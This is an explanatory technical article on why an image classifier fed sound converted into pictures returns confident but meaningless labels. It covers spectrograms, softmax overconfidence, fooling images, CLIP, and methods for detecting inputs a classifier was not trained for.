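# Why an image classifier given audio produces meaningless output, and what this shows about task-specific AI

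## What an image classifier is and how sound can be fed to it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns the name of an object from a list its builders fixed in advance. Its arithmetic runs on any grid of numbers of the right size, so if someone turns a sound recording into a grid of pixels and passes it to the program, the program still returns a name from the list, such as "goldfish" or "baseball player". It can't reject the input, because the list has no entry for "not a photograph". The name it returns doesn't describe the sound, because the list has no entries for sounds and the program computes patterns that proved useful for telling photographs apart.

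The output is meaningless in the sense that the label has no dependable connection to whatever made the sound. The same recording, converted in the same way, still gets the same label every time, and similar recordings tend to produce similar numbers inside the program. Engineers use this similarity when they retrain image networks to classify sound, which works well.

An image classifier is a task-specific model, or narrow AI. Such models are trained for one fixed task, usually on one modality, or kind of input, such as images, sound or text. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant, can follow instructions to do many tasks without being retrained for each. An ordinary image classifier doesn't accept instructions, so a user can't tell it that the images it receives represent sounds.

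### From photograph to label

Many image classifiers learned from the data of a yearly object-naming contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each one by hand with one of 1,000 object categories. The organisers picked categories that don't contain one another, so the list can't include both "dog" and a breed of dog. A classifier's fixed list of possible answers is called its label set.

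The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 labels but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), and notes that nobody quite knows why these exact labels were chosen. The list has no category for drawings of sound. Its imbalance carries over into the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs that the training data represent. The training images are photographs that people put on the internet and that a search for some noun brings up, and a disproportionate number of them show dogs.

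ResNet-50 is an example of a network that turns a photograph into a label. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family it belongs to, networks trained on 1.28 million of these photographs. PyTorch, a widely used software library, includes a ready-made copy, and its reference page, *resnet50*, describes how the software prepares a photograph. Given a photograph of a goldfish measuring 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, the software shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a square of 224 by 224 from the middle. Each pixel holds three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so the square is a block of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

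The software next rescales those numbers to lie between 0 and 1, then subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. For red the constants are 0.485 and 0.229, which turns the brightest possible red into about 2.25 and the absence of red into about −2.12. The constants are the means and standard deviations of the colour values in ImageNet photographs, so even this step is designed for photographs.

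The network's first layer slides 64 small filters across the square. Each filter has a 7 × 7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 147 weights in all. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch of picture resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at some angle or a boundary between two colours. Each filter moves two pixels at a time, so the layer produces a stack of 64 smaller maps, each 112 × 112. Later layers process the maps from earlier layers in a similar way, combining patterns of edges into textures and parts of objects. The maps shrink in steps to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 positions on a side, while their number grows to 2,048.

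The network then averages each 7 × 7 map into a single number. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed this averaging, lists as one advantage that it sums out the spatial information. A goldfish at the left edge of a photograph therefore produces much the same averages as one at the right edge. The photograph is now reduced to a list of 2,048 numbers. These are its features, the numerical patterns that the network computes from its input and uses to decide.

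The decision itself is one more round of multiplication. For each label $k$ the network stores 2,048 weights $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$, and computes a raw score, or logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Here $h$ is the list of features, and the dot means that the network multiplies each feature by its weight and sums the results. The network does this once for each of the 1,000 labels. A feature that tends to be large in photographs of goldfish will have a positive weight in the goldfish row. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the software reports the label with the largest number.

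ResNet-50's weights are 25,557,032 adjustable numbers. Training changed them slightly with each batch of photographs to raise the score of the correct label. PyTorch reports the resulting accuracy on ImageNet as 76.1% for the original training recipe and 80.9% for a newer one. The baseline error rate, on the kind of picture the program learned from, is therefore about a fifth to a quarter.

### Sending the file, or reshaping the samples

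A digital recording starts as a waveform, a row of numbers called samples that trace the movement of the air at a microphone. The rate used for compact discs is 44,100 samples per second, so five seconds of sound make 220,500. The samples have an order in time but no width, height or colour.

The simplest approach, sending the audio file itself to the classifier, normally fails. Before the network can run, a separate piece of software called a decoder has to unpack an image file into pixels, and it checks the file's type first. The decoder in *decode_image.cpp*, the Debian operating system's copy of code from PyTorch's image library, compares the file's opening bytes with the signatures of four image formats. A JPEG file, for example, begins with the bytes 255, 216, 255. A WAV recording passes the first half of the test for WebP images, because both formats use the same general container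 and begin with the letters RIFF. It fails the second half, where the code requires "WEBPVP8" and the file has "WAVE", and the program stops with the message "Unsupported image file". Pillow, another Python image library, similarly raises an "UnidentifiedImageError" when it cannot open and identify a file as an image, according to its *PIL package (autodoc of remaining modules)*.

In such a case the classifier has returned nothing, because it never ran. This is the one route that ends in an honest error, and the protection is thin. The check concerns the file format and not what the picture shows, so a drawing of a sound saved as a PNG goes straight through. Programmers can also skip the decoder altogether and hand the network an array of numbers, which is how most experiments with sound would be done anyway. (PyTorch is in the middle of replacing these decoders. PyTorch's *Decoding and Encoding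 images* marks them as deprecated and points users to a different library, TorchCodec, for pictures as well as for audio.)

Reshaping the samples is the bluntest way to build that array. Each sample in a typical recording is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and as McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, explain, software generally divides it by 32,768 so that it lies between −1 and 1. Atif (2025), in *Audio-to-Image Encoding for Improved Voice Characteristic Detection Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, turns such a value $x$ into a grey pixel with

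$$\text{pixel} = \frac{x+1}{2} \times 255$$

Silence becomes mid-grey, the peaks of the wave become white, and the troughs become black. Atif then arranges the pixels row by row in a square, reserving the top row for the recording's length and sampling rate. Five seconds of audio at 44,100 samples per second therefore needs a square 471 pixels on a side.

The 471-pixel square is too big for the classifier described above, whose input holds 150,528 values. That is about 3.4 seconds of sound if consecutive samples fill all three colour channels, or about 1.1 seconds if the picture is grey and the three channels are identical. Using the full five seconds means discarding samples or shrinking the picture. Shrinking blends each sample with its neighbours, and the neighbour directly below is a sample from about 11 milliseconds later.

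Storing 16-bit audio samples as 8-bit pixels also loses some detail, because a sample can take 65,536 values and a pixel only 256. Sound recovered from the pixels is therefore coarser than the original recording, although Atif describes the audio as remaining intact through the conversion. *Audio Classification of Bit-Representation Waveform* (2019) avoids the rounding by drawing the binary digits of each sample as pixels. The resulting image keeps everything in the waveform but looks even less like a photograph.

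The more serious problem with reshaping is that the row breaks have nothing to do with the sound. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each row covers about five thousandths of a second. A steady tone at 196.875 cycles per second completes exactly one cycle per row, so all the rows are identical and the picture shows two vertical bands, one light and one dark. At 200 cycles per second, about a quarter of a semitone higher, each row begins 3.5 samples further along in the cycle than the row before, so the bands lean. Making the picture a little wider changes their angle, though the sound is the same. An image network will compute edge features from these bands, and the angles of the edges will partly reflect the choice of picture width.

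Atif did train a network on images that included reshaped samples, and it told two speakers apart with 98% accuracy using 1,096 images. However, the reshaped waveform filled only the green channel. The red and blue channels held summary measurements of the voice, such as its pitch and loudness, which might well have been enough to distinguish two speakers, so the experiment is weak evidence that reshaping itself works.

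### Drawing sound as a spectrogram

Almost everyone who wants to put sound through an image network first converts it to a spectrogram, which is a picture of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. McLoughlin and colleagues trace the idea to a Bell Labs machine from the 1940s that plotted the energy in a sound with a stylus on paper. They report that spectrogram-based inputs now dominate deep learning for audio.

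The calculation behind it is the short-time Fourier transform. A Fourier transform measures how strongly each of a series of pure tones is present in a stretch of waveform. Applied to a whole recording, it would show which tones occurred but not when, so the software cuts the recording into short frames, usually between 10 and 30 milliseconds long, and transforms each one separately. It fades every frame in and out because an abrupt cut would add spurious frequencies, and it overlaps the frames so that sound faded at the edge of one is captured more strongly in a neighbouring one. A common choice is a 30-millisecond frame that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time.

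McLoughlin and colleagues give a formula for the strength of tone number $k$ in frame number $m$. In slightly different notation it is

$$S_{m,k} = \left| \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} g_t \, s_{m,t} \, \exp\left(-\frac{2\pi i\, k t}{N}\right) \right|$$

Here $s_{m,t}$ is sample $t$ of the frame, $g_t$ is the fade at that sample, $N$ is the number of samples in the frame, and $i$ is the square root of −1. The exponential is a pure tone that completes exactly $k$ cycles within the frame. Multiplying the sound by the tone and summing gives a large total when the two rise and fall together and a total near zero when they don't. The vertical bars mean taking the size of the total and discarding its phase, which records where the tone was in its cycle. Each frame gives one column of numbers, and the columns are placed side by side to make the picture.

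Choosing a frame length means trading precision in time against precision in frequency. A 30-millisecond frame at 44,100 samples per second holds 1,323 samples and can separate tones about 33 hertz (cycles per second) apart. A 10-millisecond frame shows more precisely when a click occurs, but it can only separate tones at least 100 hertz apart. Whoever makes the spectrogram has to choose a length, and that choice changes how the same sound looks.

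With the 30-millisecond frame there are some 660 usable frequencies per column, evenly spaced up to 22,050 hertz. Human hearing doesn't divide things up that way. Listeners hear a large step in pitch between 200 and 400 hertz and barely any between 10,000 and 10,200. The mel scale is an attempt to measure pitch in steps that listeners judge to be equal, and the usual formula is

$$f_{\text{mel}} = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\text{Hz}}}{700}\right)$$

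By this formula, the first 1,000 hertz cover 1,000 mels, while the range from 8,000 to 9,000 hertz covers only about 123. To make a mel spectrogram, the software groups the frequencies in each column into bands equally wide in mels and adds up the energy in each. About 33 of 128 bands fall in the lowest 1,000 hertz, which is less than a twentieth of the original range. Most systems then take the logarithm of these energies so that quiet sounds remain visible next to loud ones.

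Five seconds of sound with a 10-millisecond step give about 500 columns. With 128 bands, the picture is about 500 × 128, or 64,000 values, compared with 220,500 in the original sound. In McLoughlin and colleagues' list of sound-detection systems from the past decade, picture sizes range from 30 × 24 in 2014 to 128 × 1,001 in 2023.

Recovering the exact original sound from the picture requires estimating the discarded phase. But neighbouring columns in the picture are neighbouring moments and neighbouring rows are neighbouring pitches, whereas in a reshaped waveform, adjacency in one of the two directions depends on the arbitrary width of the image. *Speech Recognition* (2018) adds a biological argument: different regions of the cochlea, in the inner ear, respond to different frequencies, so what the ear passes to the brain at any instant is comparable to a single column of a spectrogram.

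A spectrogram still has to fit the classifier's input, and the standard preparation used for the goldfish suits it poorly. Resizing the 500 × 128 picture to make its shorter side 256 pixels doubles it to 1,000 × 256. The central 224 × 224 crop then keeps only about 1.1 seconds from the middle of the recording and removes the eight lowest and eight highest frequency bands. A single bark in the first second would be lost. Squashing the entire picture into the square instead would compress time by a factor of more than two and stretch the frequency axis. In its general instructions, PyTorch warns people working with photographs that the wrong preparation may lead to lower accuracy or incorrect outputs.

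A spectrogram has one value per point, but the network takes three, one for each colour channel. Wyse (2017), in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, copies the single value into all three channels, which gives a grey picture. Others use the coloured version that plotting software produces, though McLoughlin and colleagues see no logical justification for this. The colours depend on the software and its version. For example, the default palette in MATLAB, a program for technical computing, ran from blue to red until 2014 and from blue to yellow afterwards. A network trained on photos has features that respond to colour, so updating the plotting software could in principle change the label.

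### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

A spectrogram looks like a picture, but its axes represent different things. In a photograph both axes are directions in space. A goldfish moved towards the top of the frame is still a goldfish, and image networks take advantage of this by applying the same filters everywhere and averaging over position at the end. In a spectrogram the horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is frequency. Sliding a shape sideways is harmless because a bark that comes a second later is still a bark. Sliding it upwards raises the pitch, and *Pruning vs XNOR-Net* (2021) points out that this can turn an adult's voice into a child's or into something else entirely. The averaging that makes a photo classifier robust therefore discards much of the information in a spectrogram's vertical axis.

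Size also works differently in a spectrogram. An object that appears twice as large in a photograph is usually just closer to the camera. Enlarging a shape in a spectrogram makes the sound last longer and cover a wider span of frequencies, which may make it a different sound. McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that audio systems need scale to be carefully matched between training and use. The resizing described above was not designed to do this.

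Images and spectrograms also differ in how things overlap. In a photograph, an object hides whatever is behind it, so nearly every pixel belongs to a single thing. If a dog barks while a car passes, though, the microphone records the sum of the two sound waves, and a point in the spectrogram can contain energy from both. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024), a thesis, calls this property transparency. The term is slightly inaccurate, because the brightnesses don't simply add. Two equally strong tones at the same frequency can combine into anything from silence to a tone twice as strong as either, depending on how their peaks line up.

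The parts of a single sound also lie far apart in the picture. A sung or played note consists of a fundamental frequency and a series of harmonics at multiples of it, so a note at 220 hertz also has energy at 440, 660 and 880. On the 128-band mel picture, these four components appear as thin lines spread over about 20 bands. After the picture is doubled in size, the closest two lines are about 11 pixels apart, but a filter in ResNet's first layer is only 7 pixels tall, so it can't cover both at once. Deeper layers cover larger areas, but they learned to combine parts that touch.

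If the note rises an octave to 440 hertz, its harmonics move to 880, 1,320 and 1,760. On an evenly spaced frequency axis, the gaps between the lines double, so the pattern moves up and spreads out. Wyse suggests that a logarithmic frequency axis partly fixes this, since equal ratios then take up equal distances, but he expects the scattered energy to remain a problem for filters built for images. Texture raises a similar problem. Two patches of matching texture at opposite corners of a photograph may both be grass, in an example from McLoughlin and colleagues, but matching textures at 0–50 hertz and 16,000–18,000 hertz in a spectrogram are unlikely to be related.

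How much this matters depends on what the network was trained on. *Music Classification* (2021), a tutorial, says that spectrograms suit image-style networks well because nearby points are correlated and shifts in time are harmless. It notes that networks redesigned to take harmonics into account have performed about as well as ordinary ones. But this applies to networks trained on sound, which can learn what vertical position means and which distant lines belong together. A network trained only on photographs has had no chance to learn either.

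Wyse used features from VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, to blend two spectrograms, keeping the structure of one and the texture of the other. This technique produces striking results with paintings and photographs. The spectrograms combined in interesting ways as pictures, but the sounds were much less convincing than the visual equivalent, and he heard artefacts that were absent when he used a small network trained on 2,000 recordings of everyday sounds. The small network also treated frequencies as channels instead of as a vertical axis, so the training data may not account for the whole difference. Wyse judged the sounds by listening, without a measured score.

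## Why the classifier names an object whatever it is given

The classifier's label set contains no correct answer for a spectrogram, so its output would be wrong even if the spectrogram looked like an ordinary photograph. Two other causes contribute to the failure. The classifier learned its features by telling photographed objects apart, and a spectrogram's statistics differ from those of the photographs it was trained on.

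The label set can cause the failure by itself. On a close-up photograph of a human face, the network's filters for edges, textures and parts work as they do on any other photograph. But only three of the labels are kinds of person, so for nearly everyone no label fits. Better features can't help while the list stays the same. No label fits a recording of thunder either, even if the network's features separate thunder perfectly from every other sound.

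The classifier's labels include many dog breeds, so some recordings of barking have a correct label. An unmodified network could only find it by luck, because it learned features that distinguish breeds by how they look in photographs, and nothing in its training connected the stripes in a bark's spectrogram to any breed.

A spectrogram's unfamiliar statistics, such as its brightness levels and edge directions, have more to do with how confident the answer looks than with why the classifier names an object. Training adjusted the network's weights only in response to photographs, so its response to anything else is a by-product of those weights and may be confident or hesitant.

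### Softmax compares the labels only with each other

The network's last step turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For label $k$ out of $K$ labels,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the label's logit and $e$ is about 2.718. With three labels and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. They add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Engineers call the largest of these the model's confidence, and people often read it as the chance that the answer is right.

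Multiplying all three logits by five keeps the labels in the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.993, 0.007 and less than 0.0001, so a modest preference becomes near-certainty. Adding a constant to all three has no effect, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. Logits of −98, −99 and −99.9 give the same 0.66 as before. So if a picture matched none of the labels and every logit were very low as a result, the probabilities would not show it.

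The formula has no output for "none of these". The closest it comes is giving every label an equal probability, which is 0.001 each with 1,000 labels, and the software still reports whichever label is ahead in the last decimal place. An even split is also ambiguous, because a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should split the probability too. A label can also get a high probability without matching the input well. If its score is 6.9 higher than those of 999 equally poor alternatives, it gets half the probability, and a lead of 11.5 gives it 99%.

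Builders can add a label for "none of these", but the classifier will choose it only when its logit is higher than those of the 1,000 other labels. The builders also have to choose training examples that represent everything the other labels leave out.

### How scaling an input makes one label nearly certain

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that something very similar to multiplying the logits by five happens in ReLU networks, a large class, when the input grows. These networks apply a rule between layers called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem allows for convolution filters, shortcut connections between layers and pooling, so it applies to ResNet-50.

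For any particular input, some units in the network pass a number on and the others output zero. While that pattern of zeros stays the same, all the layers together amount to one linear formula, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here $x$ is the list of input values, and the weights $v_k$ and constants $a_k$ hold throughout a flat-sided region of possible inputs. A finite number of such regions fills the whole space. The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights $v_k$ in any region. If so, then for almost every input $x$ there is some label $k$ for which

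$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

For almost every input, multiplying it by a large enough factor $\alpha$ brings one label's probability arbitrarily close to 1. The exceptions are inputs for which two labels tie exactly. Hein and colleagues call the condition for this result very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant.

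In the proof, the input moves in a straight line away from the point where all values are zero as $\alpha$ grows, crossing from region to region. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it, so the input can't leave a region and return. There are finitely many regions, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There the logit of label $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. As $\alpha$ increases further, the logit of the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ gains on every other logit at a steady rate, while the constants $a_k$ stay fixed. If there is only one other label, the constants are equal, and the gain is 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, the leading label's probability is already 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only means that $\alpha$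 must be larger before the probability gets this high.

The paper notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture can't be scaled without limit. The same is true of a spectrogram saved as an image. The theorem is more relevant when a programmer skips the image decoder and gives the network an array. Forgetting the usual division of raw audio samples by 32,768 makes the input larger by that factor.

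Experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest that much smaller factors are enough. They multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise, looking for the smallest factor that brought a network to 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two networks trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then clipped the enlarged values to the valid pixel range. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the image is mostly white with specks. Each of the four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images. The theorem's argument doesn't apply when pixel values are limited, but some valid images still get meaningless labels with very high confidence.

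Some network designs avoid the runaway growth. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers for each input separately, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation bounds them only for the training data. They also propose a "none of these" label whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features. When the features double, the ordinary logits roughly double and the weighted sum quadruples, so the extra label wins far enough from the training data. Closer to the training data, this is not guaranteed, and the label depends on training with examples of unfamiliar pictures.

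A different design, the radial basis function network, has the opposite behaviour to a ReLU network. It computes each logit from the distances between the input and $N$ stored training examples $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_{kl}$ sets how much example $l$ counts for label $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Far from every example all the terms shrink towards zero, all the logits become equal, and each label gets close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

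$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between two labels' weights. With ten labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of 2.64 guarantees that every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11. Such a network would still name an object when given a spectrogram, since one label is nearly always slightly ahead. Its low confidence would at least give a warning.

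### Confidence on noise and on unrelated pictures

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence without scaling anything. They trained four ordinary networks on four collections of small pictures and tested each on its own kind of picture, other collections and noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. The table gives average confidence.

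| Training pictures | Labels | Own kind of picture | Other collections | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Objects of 100 kinds (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 |

A network that gave every label equal confidence would score 0.10 with ten labels and 0.01 with 100. All the averages on unfamiliar pictures are far above that but below the average on familiar ones. Where they fall within that range is hard to predict. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, average confidence was higher on blurred noise than on photographs of classrooms (0.738). The digit network's highest average on unfamiliar pictures, 0.821, was for handwritten letters, which resemble digits, and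 its confidence was much lower on noise.

These networks are small, the pictures are tiny, and none of the test images is a spectrogram, so the numbers can't be applied to an ImageNet classifier given sound. Hein and colleagues also searched near each noise image for the version that produced the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence then rose to 1.000 for all four networks. They could reduce it by training the networks to have low confidence on noise.

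### Pictures evolved to fool a classifier

The best-known demonstration of confident but meaningless output is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used an evolutionary algorithm to generate pictures for AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet photographs. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each of the 1,000 labels. At each step it picked one of these pictures at random, altered it at random and passed the result to the network. If the new picture got a higher probability for any label than that label's current picture had, it replaced that picture.

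The results depended on how the program made its pictures. When it started from static and altered pixels one by one, the classifier's median confidence across all labels was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although pictures for 45 labels reached 99%. A second version generated pictures from mathematical functions of pixel position, which produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs. People who didn't know the intended label couldn't recognise the objects in these pictures.

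Once people were told the label, they could often see what the network had responded to. The "baseball" picture had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. For many pictures, removing some copies of a repeated element slightly lowered the network's confidence, which suggests that it was adding up evidence from parts without checking how they fitted together. To assign a label, the network needs only the features that distinguish that label from the others, and an image can have these without containing the object. Nguyen and colleagues explain the confidence by noting that a classifier divides all possible pictures among its labels, and a label's share may be far larger than the part its training photographs occupy.

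It was harder to fool the network into assigning a high probability to a dog or cat label. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests one possible reason is that the labels include many similar breeds, so an image that raises one breed's logit also raises the others', and softmax divides the probability among them. Another is that the network had seen more dogs and cats in training.

Some of the pictures evolved on one network also got the same label from another. The share was about 64% between two copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights, and around 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs.

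This was also an early test of the "none of these" label. The researchers added a 1,001st label for fooling pictures, retrained the network with 9,000 examples and ran the evolution again. Median confidence dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method failed on a network for handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of adding new fooling pictures to the training set. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a network learns to tell generated patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

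Unlike a spectrogram, a fooling picture is the product of a long search. The experiment shows that a classifier can confidently label a meaningless picture, but not how often it would do so for an arbitrary one. Regular patterns were much better than static at fooling the classifier, which may be relevant because a spectrogram of music has some of that regularity in its stacks of parallel lines. Whether this raises a classifier's confidence is untested.

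### When different inputs produce the same features

Confidence does tend to fall on unfamiliar pictures, and Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, set out to explain why. Leaving out the constant, which is usually small in trained networks, a logit is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

The length $\lVert h \rVert$ measures how strongly the features respond overall, $\lVert w_k \rVert$ is the length of the label's list of weights, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and those weights. Making $h$ five times longer multiplies every logit by five, as in the softmax example, and making it shorter makes the probabilities more even. The later layers respond strongly to patterns that distinguish the training labels. An unrelated picture usually lacks those patterns or has them in odd combinations,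 so its features tend to be weaker and to line up poorly with any one label's weights.

To test this across a whole space of pictures, the researchers shrank handwritten digits to black-and-white grids of 9 × 9 pixels, which allow $2^{81}$ patterns. They trained a network on the digits, gave it more than 100 million random grids and collected the ones it classified with the highest confidence. These were noisy, but all had digit-like features. When an input consists of two or three numbers, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar one is to scale it up, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional diagrams have therefore misled people's intuition about large networks.

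The classifier's confidence sometimes stays high on unfamiliar inputs, possibly because of extrapolation or overlap. In extrapolation, an unfamiliar input produces features beyond those of the training data, far inside the region assigned to one label. In overlap, an unfamiliar input produces the same features as a familiar one. ResNet-50 computes far fewer features than it has input values, so many different pictures must have nearly the same features. If two inputs have identical features, no calculation on the features alone can tell them apart.

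Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each contributed using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one (50% is chance). They trained a small ResNet on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC was 88.4% for a score based on the softmax probabilities and 92.6% for one based on how common the features were in training. They attributed the 4.2-point difference mainly to extrapolation, and the 7.4 points between 92.6% and a perfect score to overlap.

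The results behind these averages varied considerably between image collections. For the networks trained on digits and on clothing, extrapolation caused a larger loss than overlap (9.7 points against 1.5 for clothing). Overlap caused the larger loss for house numbers and the two collections of small photographs, reaching 17.5 points for the one with 100 labels. The 4.2 points also include confusion caused by ambiguous training images, and the method counts as overlap any loss caused by a poor estimate of how common features are. Overlap almost disappeared when the researchers took a network of a different design, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on five other collections.

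All of these training collections contain few ambiguous pictures, which makes it easier to recognize unfamiliar input from softmax probabilities. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), the training data included digits that could pass for more than one number. A network trained on them should often spread its probability over several labels. On pictures of clothing, the spread took arbitrary values that the researchers couldn't distinguish from those on digits. Confidence on unfamiliar input is thus often high, though not always, and its usefulness for identifying such input depends partly on the training data.

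### Classifiers that take their labels as text

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, seems to escape the fixed list, because the user types in the labels. It has two encoders, which turn raw input into features, one for images and one for text. Training taught it to predict which image goes with which piece of text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how to use it as a zero-shot classifier, meaning one that gets no labelled examples of the task. The user supplies the names of the possible answers. CLIP computes the features $t_k$ of each name and the features $h$ of the image, measures how closely each pair points in the same direction, scales the result and applies softmax:

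$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(h, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(h, t_j)/\tau)}$$

The scale $\tau$ is a single number. The paper describes the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier, which play the same role as the stored weights $w_k$ in ResNet-50. The denominator still sums only over the names supplied, so if a user offers "dog" and "cat" and shows CLIP a teapot, the two probabilities add up to one. CLIP compares "something else" with the image like any other caption, so adding it provides no special way to reject the other names.

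In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested a range of classifiers and object detectors that take their labels as text. These models frequently gave one of the supplied labels to objects that weren't on the list. When they were set to catch most of the listed objects, many of their reports were wrong, and settings that avoided wrong reports missed many listed objects. Supplying more and more labels made the models worse at both recognising listed objects and rejecting the rest.

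When users can type in the labels, they can at least include the right answer for a spectrogram. No published study appears to record which labels an unmodified ImageNet classifier gives to spectrograms of ordinary sounds, or with what confidence, though the test would probably take an afternoon. Researchers who use these networks for sound retrain them first to make them work, as in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification* (2020).

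The closest published test used CLIP on vibrations in an optical fibre. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) turned recordings from 12 neighbouring positions along a fibre into spectrograms and arranged the 12 as a coloured mosaic. Six labels (digging, knocking, watering, shaking, walking and background) covered everything in the test, so every mosaic had a correct label available. CLIP with the text labels alone did clearly worse than a version that could also compare each mosaic with labelled examples. With 16 examples per label and no change to either encoder, that version reached 90.2% accuracy. The image features therefore contained information about the vibrations, but CLIP's training on captioned web images hadn't matched it to the right words.

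## Detecting inputs a classifier was not trained for

The simplest way to keep sound out of an image classifier is to check the type of input before the network runs. An image decoder already does this for files, so it rejects a WAV recording. A programmer can extend the check by recording where each input came from and accepting only pictures from a camera. Such rules take little computation and are rarely wrong about the cases they cover, but they don't test what the picture shows. A spectrogram saved as a PNG passes the file check, and a photograph of something missing from the label set passes both checks.

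To catch those cases, a program has to examine the picture itself. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source other than the training distribution. Most OOD detectors compute a number for each input and flag the input if that number crosses a threshold. Builders can set the threshold without any OOD pictures, for instance at the value that lets through 95% of pictures from the training distribution.

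Papers usually report AUROC and the share of foreign inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the 95% threshold. AUROC is written here as a fraction, so 0.5 is chance.

### Scores computed from a trained network

The standard baseline is maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence under another name:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The detector flags an input when this number is low. It needs no extra computation, but it discards the overall level of the logits.

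The energy score keeps that level. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, gives it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

where $T$ is an adjustable constant. With $T = 1$, the logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the softmax example have an energy of −2.4. Lowering all three by 100 raises it to 97.6. Familiar inputs are supposed to have low energy, so the detector would flag the second set. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities that training tries to improve. A single large logit is also enough to make the energy low, so a picture that gets a very high logit for "baseball" passes under either score.

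Other detectors work from the features. For the Mahalanobis distance, the builder first runs the training photographs through the network and computes the average feature list $\mu_k$ for each label. A table called the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, records how much the features vary around those averages and which ones vary together. The score for a new picture with features $h$ is its distance to the nearest average:

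$$d(x) = \min_k \, (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

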